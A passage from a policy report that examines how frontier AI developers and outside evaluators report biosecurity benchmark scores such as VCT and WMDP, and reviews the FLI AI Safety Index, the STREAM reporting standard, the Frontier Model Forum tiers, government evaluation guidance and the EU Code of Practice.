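The 5% limit is the same for every test and is not adjusted for chance, as the researchers acknowledge. On a set of 60 questions, a gap of three answers is five points, so ordinary variation between runs could trigger a flag. On VCT, repeated runs of one model seem to differ by only about a point, so a five-point gap almost certainly comes from a difference in how the two organisations ran the test. The limit would have flagged the 15-point gap between OpenAI's and SecureBio's scores for o3, but not the 2.4 points that web search added to GPT-6 Astra's score on World-Class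 Biology.

A complete record under this scheme can still leave out information a biosecurity reader needs. For a question-and-answer test, the basic settings are only the randomness of the model's answers and the maximum length of its output. A developer could disclose both without disclosing how often the model refused to answer or whether the filters were on.

The main findings don't include separate figures for biosecurity tests. Across safety benchmarks as a group, developers were the only source for just 0.8%, compared with 15.1% for tests of AI agents. VCT may be an exception, because outsiders can't get its questions without SecureBio's agreement. The project is more useful to biosecurity readers as a model for a tracker than as a source of scores.

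### The Future of Life Institute's index

Ghosh and colleagues deliberately don't grade developers. The Future of Life Institute does, and it publishes the grades about twice a year. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Testing for dangerous capabilities comes under an area called Risk Assessment, which has six indicators:

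- tests of dangerous capabilities
- how openly the company describes its elicitation
- human uplift trials
- independent review of the company's own tests
- outside testing before release
- rewards for people who report safety problems

The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, from model cards, research papers, news reports and a survey of the companies. Five of the nine companies answered the survey. This was the first time xAI did not answer. Seven experts then gave each company a letter grade in each area they covered, judging it against fixed standards, not against the other companies. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades to get each company's overall grade.

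Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for Risk Assessment. Meta got a D+, xAI a D−, and Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F. The institute puts OpenAI slightly ahead because it ran a broader set of tests and used several outside testers. One expert thought xAI's testing had "gaping holes", including no results on AI research ability. No company had run an uplift trial on the main model the index considered, and almost none had an independent review of its safety tests.

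These grades measure how well a company tests its models and how much it discloses, not what the models can do. DeepSeek's F doesn't indicate how much virology knowledge its model has. A company could get a good grade by publishing thorough tests that show its model is dangerous.

Biology is also only a small part of the result. The indicator for dangerous capability tests covers computer security and other dangers as well as biology. The experts chose their own weights, but with equal weights this indicator would make up a sixth of the Risk Assessment grade and about 3% of the overall grade.

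Small differences between grades may not mean much either. If four experts gave a company B−, C+, C+ and C, the average would be 2.33 on the institute's scale, a C+. If the last expert had given a D instead, the average would be 2.08, a C.

The evidence behind the grades is sometimes more useful than the grades. The previous edition, from winter 2025, included a sheet of what each company had disclosed about its biological and chemical tests. The Future of Life Institute recorded how each developer had used VCT:

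| Developer and model | Virology test in the developer's report |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | VCT with images |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Virology troubleshooting with images, plus SecureBio's own run of VCT |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | SecureBio's questions with a single correct choice |
| xAI, Grok 4 | VCT, text questions only |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Unnamed tests, with no details |
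| DeepSeek R1, Z.ai GLM-4.6, Alibaba Qwen3-Max | None mentioned |

Four companies had reported VCT scores, but they used at least three versions of the test. The scores were therefore much harder to compare than a reader would think from knowing only that four developers use VCT.

The institute has to assume that companies' reports are truthful, because it can't verify them. It also acknowledges that it can't always distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. The newest grades don't cover the cards for Grok 4.6 or GPT-6 Astra because of the June cutoff.

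### What limits outside comparisons

Refusals are a growing problem for evaluators who use the public version of a model. Justen's study ends in April 2025, and some later models, such as Claude Opus 4, refuse most of the questions on some of SecureBio's tests. Repeating the study today through public access would partly measure how often each model refuses. Unless a model's weights are public, only its developer can provide a version without safeguards.

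The tests that outsiders can run freely, such as WMDP, tend to be the least informative about the newest models. SecureBio keeps the VCT questions private, so other researchers can't easily check its results. Sharing the questions more widely would allow more checking but make leaks more likely.

Before a model is public, its developer decides which outside evaluators get access, which version they get, and for how long. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing fits with its own use of a new model, and it wrote that the testing finished after a period of broad internal use. The institute thinks payments from developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, limit the independence of outside testers. SecureBio's rules on funding reduce this concern but can't remove it, since a developer could choose a different evaluator next time.

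### Comparisons that hold up

The most reliable outside comparisons are between models that one evaluator ran on the same questions, with few refusals and a gap larger than chance would explain. SecureBio's VCT scores for o3 and the GPT-5.5 checkpoint meet the first two conditions, and their gap of about eight points is just outside the margin of error. Justen's results meet all three for the largest differences, such as the rise in VCT scores between 2022 and 2025. His WMDP biology scores can't be used to rank the strongest models, because those models are too close to the test's ceiling for any differences to show.

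Refusals can be compared only when both models have the same filters, so SecureBio's BioTIER result can't be used to compare refusals by GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. The Future of Life Institute's grades can support a claim that OpenAI tests its models more thoroughly than xAI does, but they don't show which company's model is more capable.

Outside scores can also help readers interpret a developer's scores. If SecureBio and a developer both test the same model, the gap between their results shows roughly how much the developer's method raises or lowers the score. For OpenAI, that gap was 15 points on o3 but about two on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's current method therefore seems to give scores close to SecureBio's, so readers can compare OpenAI's newer VCT results with SecureBio's results for other companies' models if they allow for an error of a few points.

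One shared model can show whether a developer's scores are roughly in line with everyone else's or far above them. It isn't enough to convert every score exactly, because the same difference in methods affected o1's score more than o3's. If SecureBio tested Grok 4.6 on VCT, a score near 67% would mean that SpaceXAI's model does lead, and a score near 50% would mean that most of the lead came from how SpaceXAI ran the test.

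## Proposed reporting standards and how far developers meet them

Outside evaluators test only some models, so readers who want to compare the others depend on what developers disclose in model cards. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, is the most detailed proposal for what a card should disclose about biological and chemical tests. Its eight authors include researchers from SecureBio, METR, Stanford and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and they consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Medical researchers use a similar checklist, CONSORT, to report clinical trials.

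### What STREAM covers

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What the card should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and kind of attacker that the test concerns, what score would show that the model has or lacks the capability, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, the answer format and scoring, the origin of the answer key, and who or what graded the answers |
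| Model elicitation | 3 | The version tested, the active safeguards, and the methods used to get the model's best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | The main scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs, and any results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human comparison group were, how they scored and under what conditions, or why there is no such group and what readers can use instead |
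| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, the evidence that would have changed it, a forecast for the coming months, how long the safety team had to consider the results, and any disagreements |

No single test normally has to meet all 28 criteria. Three of the grading criteria apply to human graders and three to model graders, and a multiple-choice test needs neither set. Three of the baseline criteria apply if the developer has a human comparison group, and the other two apply if it doesn't. With a human comparison group, a multiple-choice test therefore has to meet 20 criteria, and a model-graded test has to meet 23.

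Each criterion has a minimum level and a full-credit level. For the human comparison group, the minimum is to report the number of people and their qualifications, and full credit also requires the developer to explain how it recruited them. A reviewer gives a test zero points if it falls short of the minimum, half a point if it meets it, and one point if it also has all or most of the full-credit details. The reviewer grades each test separately, except on the five interpretation criteria, which can apply once to the whole card. McCaslin and colleagues consider a card detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

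The information must also be in the card itself. If SecureBio's paper on VCT gives the human scores but the developer's card doesn't, the card gets no credit for them. This rule protects readers when a test changes. The original VCT paper lists 322 questions, so a reader who relied on it would have the wrong number if the developer had used the 279 questions in VCT-V2.

STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. A developer could run a badly designed test, describe it perfectly and get full marks. STREAM also does little to discourage developers from leaving tests out, because reviewers grade only the tests that appear in the card. Developers must mention other important evidence to get full credit for interpretation, but they decide what counts as important. Version 1 covers question-based tests and similar benchmarks, and gives only preliminary advice on human uplift trials.

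### The six criteria that matter most for comparing scores

Six of STREAM's criteria are directly relevant to whether two scores are comparable. The last column of the table gives an informal assessment of SpaceXAI's VCT score for Grok 4.6 against these criteria.

| Detail | Minimum | Full credit | Grok 4.6 on VCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions used | The number the model answered | If this was only part of the test, the total number and how the developer chose the part | Not given |
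| Answer format | The format, including which variant if the test has several | Any departure from the test designer's recommended method, with a reason | Not given |
| Version | Which version the developer tested, and whether it was the released one | If it wasn't, an estimate of how much the two differ in ability | The final version |
| Safeguards | Which were active, and whether testers tried to get around them | How hard the testers tried, or why they didn't, and the effect of any refusals | Production safeguards off, but no refusal rate |
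| Elicitation | Prompts, sampling, tools and agent software, in brief | The same in detail, with sample prompts where possible and limits on time or length | Reasoning effort, but no prompts or number of attempts |
| Runs | A margin of error or similar measure | The number of runs as well | Neither |

On this reading, Grok 4.6's VCT result meets the criterion on versions, perhaps partly meets the one on safeguards, and fails the other four. The main obstacles to comparing it with GPT-5.5 were the missing number of questions and answer format, both of which SpaceXAI could have reported in one sentence.

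### Three cards from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to grade OpenAI's card for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts worked independently and wrote down their reasons for each grade. Only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini card, because the team was short of time. All three researchers then discussed every grade and settled a few remaining disagreements by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered their objections before finalising the grades.

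The table shows how many of the applicable criteria each test at least partly met. For Claude and Gemini, it shows the highest count for any test in the card.

| Card | Test | Criteria at least partly met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | VCT (early variant) and WMDP | 5 of 19 | 26% |

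Reed and colleagues may have swapped the totals for ProtocolQA and Claude's LAB-Bench. OpenAI's ProtocolQA has open-ended answers that need a grader, so it should have more applicable criteria than a multiple-choice test. Either way, both tests at least partly met about half of the criteria.

Reed and colleagues also took the best grade that any test received on each of the 23 criteria. Eight criteria were fully met by at least one card, another eight were only partly met by any card, and the remaining seven were met by none. A developer that copied the best reporting from all three cards would score 12 points out of 23, or 52%.

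Some of the gaps would be easy to close. Google DeepMind's card lacked human scores that the company could have copied from the tests' own papers. Those scores put Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead of the human experts on three of the six tests and roughly level with them on the others. The original chart showed only that Gemini had improved on earlier Gemini models.

All three cards also omitted other details, including sample questions and a full account of elicitation. Anthropic's card includes a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers can't tell whether it tests factual recall or planning. One sample question, with the dangerous parts removed, would have made that clear.

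These counts weight every criterion equally, but for someone comparing scores, a missing answer format matters far more than a missing forecast about the next model.

The grades also depend on judgment. Reed and colleagues expect reasonable people to disagree with some of them, and all three researchers had helped to write STREAM. The three companies' cards were probably better than average, because the researchers chose cards with enough detail to grade.

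### Reporting since spring 2025

Reed and colleagues recommended that others grade newer model cards, but no one seems to have done a second STREAM grading, and no major developer seems to have adopted the STREAM template.

Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison, *Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, reports that Anthropic's model card discloses details of its agent software and tools, its helpful-only model versions, human and AI comparison scores, and the thresholds for its tests. These details correspond to several of STREAM's criteria, but the institute did not record whether they were complete enough for full credit.

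The 2026 cards are better by some of STREAM's criteria and worse by others. OpenAI's indicative thresholds help readers interpret scores, but SpaceXAI's card would probably lose credit for having no human scores. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. That may still be true across the industry, but nobody has graded enough cards to check.

Outside reports can have better information than the developer's own card. SecureBio, whose testing rules expand on the AEF-1 standard, published the number of runs and the refusals for GPT-5.5. Under STREAM's single-document rule, OpenAI would get credit for these details only if it included them in its card.

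### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

AI companies have discussed their own rules for reporting biology tests. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information into three tiers:

- **Public:** the research question, the general method, the models tested, the main results and the limitations of the study. For tests that are already public, developers should publish both the methods and the results in full.
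- **Trusted networks:** detailed methods, exact threat scenarios and detailed interpretation of the results. Members of these networks may include government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers.
- **Private:** weaknesses in a particular model that someone could exploit, training data and private test questions. Usually only the developer, the evaluator and sometimes a government agency would see these.

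The tiers and STREAM agree on a good deal. Both would have developers publish a sample question with any hazardous parts removed, describe the human participants, and admit the limitations of the test. The main differences concern the details that readers need to interpret a score:

| Detail | STREAM | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of a private test | Public, including the number of questions and the format | General description public, details for trusted networks |
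| Elicitation | Public, unless sensitive | Details for trusted networks |
| Threat scenario | Kind of attacker, kind of weapon and the AI's role public | Full version for trusted networks |
| What the results mean for risk | Thresholds and reasoning public | Summary public, detailed interpretation for trusted networks |

The tiers therefore give the public the most detail about the tests least useful for comparing the newest models. A developer would publish its full method for WMDP, which is saturated. For VCT, which is private, the Forum asks for a general description of the method and enough about the analysis to put the results in context. Developers might differ on whether this includes the answer format.

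Elicitation is the most contested item. In a footnote, the Forum acknowledges that many experts wanted developers to publish elicitation details, but there wasn't enough agreement to put them in the public tier. It suggests that developers could instead publish the number of hours they spent on elicitation, or general facts such as whether the model had tools. This would help readers judge how hard a developer tried, but wouldn't show whether a model had one attempt at each question or five.

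The right tier can also depend on the result. Some of the experts think a developer should disclose more when it claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and there is less to hide. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer may keep most details private and publish only the overall level of risk. This sensibly limits harm, but it makes the most capable models the hardest to compare. Leading companies already treat their best models as possibly dangerous, so the exception could cover most of the models that readers care about.

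### Hazard, burden and attestation

The settings a reader needs vary widely in how dangerous they are to publish. An attacker gains nothing from knowing that a test had 322 questions, that the model had to pick every correct answer, or that the developer ran it ten times. The same is true of the reasoning effort and the rule for counting refusals. Methods for getting around safeguards are clearly hazardous, and the data a developer used to make a model better at dangerous tasks might be too. Prompts fall in between, since a prompt that gets better answers on a test could also help an attacker.

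Fear of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold some elicitation details, but not the basic facts about a test. Companies may also want to protect commercial secrets, which Reed and colleagues think could explain why the three cards included so little about elicitation.

For details that are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues propose attestation:

1. The developer gives the withheld details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute.
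2. The body makes a public statement about what it saw, for example that the elicitation followed good practice.
3. The developer includes the statement in its card and confirms which details it shared.
4. A reviewer using STREAM then treats the details as disclosed.

Attestation works best for questions about one developer, such as whether it tried hard enough to find dangerous abilities. It is less useful for comparing two developers, because confirming that both followed good practice doesn't show whether they used the same settings. A body that had seen both sets of details could solve this by stating that the developers had used the same questions, format and number of attempts. STREAM doesn't require such a statement. It would be a small addition, although both companies would need to share their details with the same body.

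The other objection is the amount of work. A card with ten multiple-choice tests and human scores for each would have to meet up to 155 criteria (15 for each test and five for the whole card), or 185 if a model graded the answers to all ten tests. But many answers would be the same for every test. The STREAM template lets developers describe their models, threat scenarios and usual elicitation methods once, and McCaslin and colleagues found that many of the criteria take a few sentences to answer.

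STREAM also requires few new experiments. A developer that didn't test its model under other conditions, or didn't check its automatic grader against human experts, can get full credit by saying so and explaining why. Most of the work is therefore writing down what the developer already knows. Developers that find the whole standard too much could start with the six details in the earlier table, which would fit on one line for most tests.

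### What disclosure can't fix

If two developers met all of STREAM's criteria, a reader would know exactly how their tests differed but could adjust for only some of the differences.

| Difference between two cards | Can a reader adjust for it? |
|---|---|
| One counts refusals as wrong and the other leaves them out | Yes, if both give the number of refusals |
| One reports a combined score and the other reports each subject | Yes, if both cover the same subjects and the first gives enough detail to combine them in the same way |
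| One has far fewer questions | Partly, by allowing for a wider margin of error |
| They used different graders | Only roughly, if both give their graders' error rates |
| One used single-select questions and the other multiple-response | No |
| One allowed five attempts and the other allowed one | No |
| One model had web search or much more reasoning effort | No, unless the developer also ran it without them |

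o3's lead over o1 on VCT appeared only when SecureBio ran both models in the harder format, and a more detailed OpenAI card could not have revealed it.

STREAM could still encourage developers to produce comparable scores. For full credit on answer format, a developer must note and briefly justify any departure from the test designer's recommended method, which gives developers a mild incentive to use that method. They could also run the test both ways and report the second score under STREAM's criterion on alternative conditions. For a test like VCT, this would require little more than one extra set of runs, and the second score would be more useful for comparison than several pages of description.

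### Proposals for a common procedure

Government evaluators have begun to agree on how to run tests as well as how to report them. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which sets out shared good practice for tests that software or another model can grade. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, includes the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and six other members.

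The network separates scoring from the way a model produces its answers. Evaluators who want to compare models should always use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders. Whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on their purpose. Evaluators who want to know what each model can do at its best may need a different prompt for each, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look weak.

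Two VCT scores can be comparable even if the developers wrote different prompts, as long as they scored the answers the same way and made a similar effort to get the best from their models. Readers can check the scoring fairly easily if the developers disclose it, but effort is much harder to judge, so an attestation of it would be useful.

The network also warns against adjusting prompts on the same questions that produce the final score, because the result may be too high. It suggests a three-way split as a starting point:

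- two to five questions for early experiments
- 70–80% of the questions for improving the prompts and settings
- 20–30% for the final score

Basing the final score on 20–30% of the questions would make a small test less precise. For VCT, that would be 64 to 97 of the 322 questions, and the margin of error on a gap between two models scoring around 50% would rise from 7.7 points to between 14 and 17. On a 60-question test, the final score would depend on 12 to 18 questions. The network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that evaluators with very large tests can use a smaller share for tuning, but this doesn't solve the problem for small tests.

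The split could also make scores less comparable. If a test has no standard split, the network advises evaluators to make their own and document it. Two evaluators who follow this advice could report final scores on different parts of VCT. The test's designer could prevent this by publishing one official split, or by writing separate practice questions so that everyone could use the full test for the final score.

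Two of the network's other recommendations would prevent problems like those in earlier comparisons. The first is that evaluators number each version of a test, for example 1.0.0, and change the number whenever they change the test. If SpaceXAI had reported such a number, readers would know whether it used the old or the new VCT. The second is that evaluators compare early results with published scores and investigate any large gap, such as the one between the two VCT scores for o3.

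The guidance is voluntary and meant for outside evaluators, not developers. It names no biology tests and doesn't cover refusal testing, human uplift trials or how to interpret results. It would still be a good basis for an agreement on VCT, since SecureBio already recommends an answer format and developers share the test through the Frontier Model Forum. Developers would also need to agree on the version, how to treat refusals and the number of attempts.

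### What the rules require

The most detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI. The Commission says the Code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies that build the most advanced models. The Code is voluntary, but regulators will presume that companies following it comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Companies that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance in another way. The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission could start enforcing them on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

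A company that signs the Code must send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office before it puts a model on the market. The requirements that matter for comparing scores are these:

| Would the Code give evaluators this? | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The same named tests | No. Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, and the Code lists question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies as examples |
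| The settings | Yes. The report must explain how the company ran and scored each test and how it elicited the model's abilities |
| Comparisons | The report must compare scores with human baselines where they apply, and across model versions and settings |
| Results before safeguards | Partly. The report must compare the risk with safeguards in place and the risk with the model fully elicited |
| Sample answers | At least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test |

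The rule on results before safeguards covers risk estimates, so it doesn't specifically require a score from a helpful-only model. But a company would struggle to make the comparison without testing such a model. The random samples would also let the AI Office see whether a model had to pick one answer or several, even if the company didn't report it.

The Code is stricter than STREAM in requiring signatories to report all results relevant to understanding the risks, so a company couldn't leave out an alarming score from a relevant test. However, the Model Report goes to the AI Office, so it doesn't help a member of the public who has only the two companies' cards. The AI Office could compare their settings in detail, but if the companies had used different tests or formats, it would have as much trouble ranking their models as anyone else.

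American states have also begun to regulate these companies. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), drafted from the point of view of an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53, California's frontier AI transparency law. It has a section on what model reports should contain. Companies that operate in both the EU and California could probably use much of the same material for both, which would weaken the argument that detailed reporting takes too much work.

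The Code's rules on outside evaluators are the part most likely to produce comparable public scores. Signatories must give an adequate number of these evaluators free access to the most capable released version of a model, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already met the Code's criteria. A company can set rules for disclosing results, but it generally can't block or delay publication for more than 30 business days. If one evaluator got this access from several companies, it could run the same test on all their models and publish the scores.
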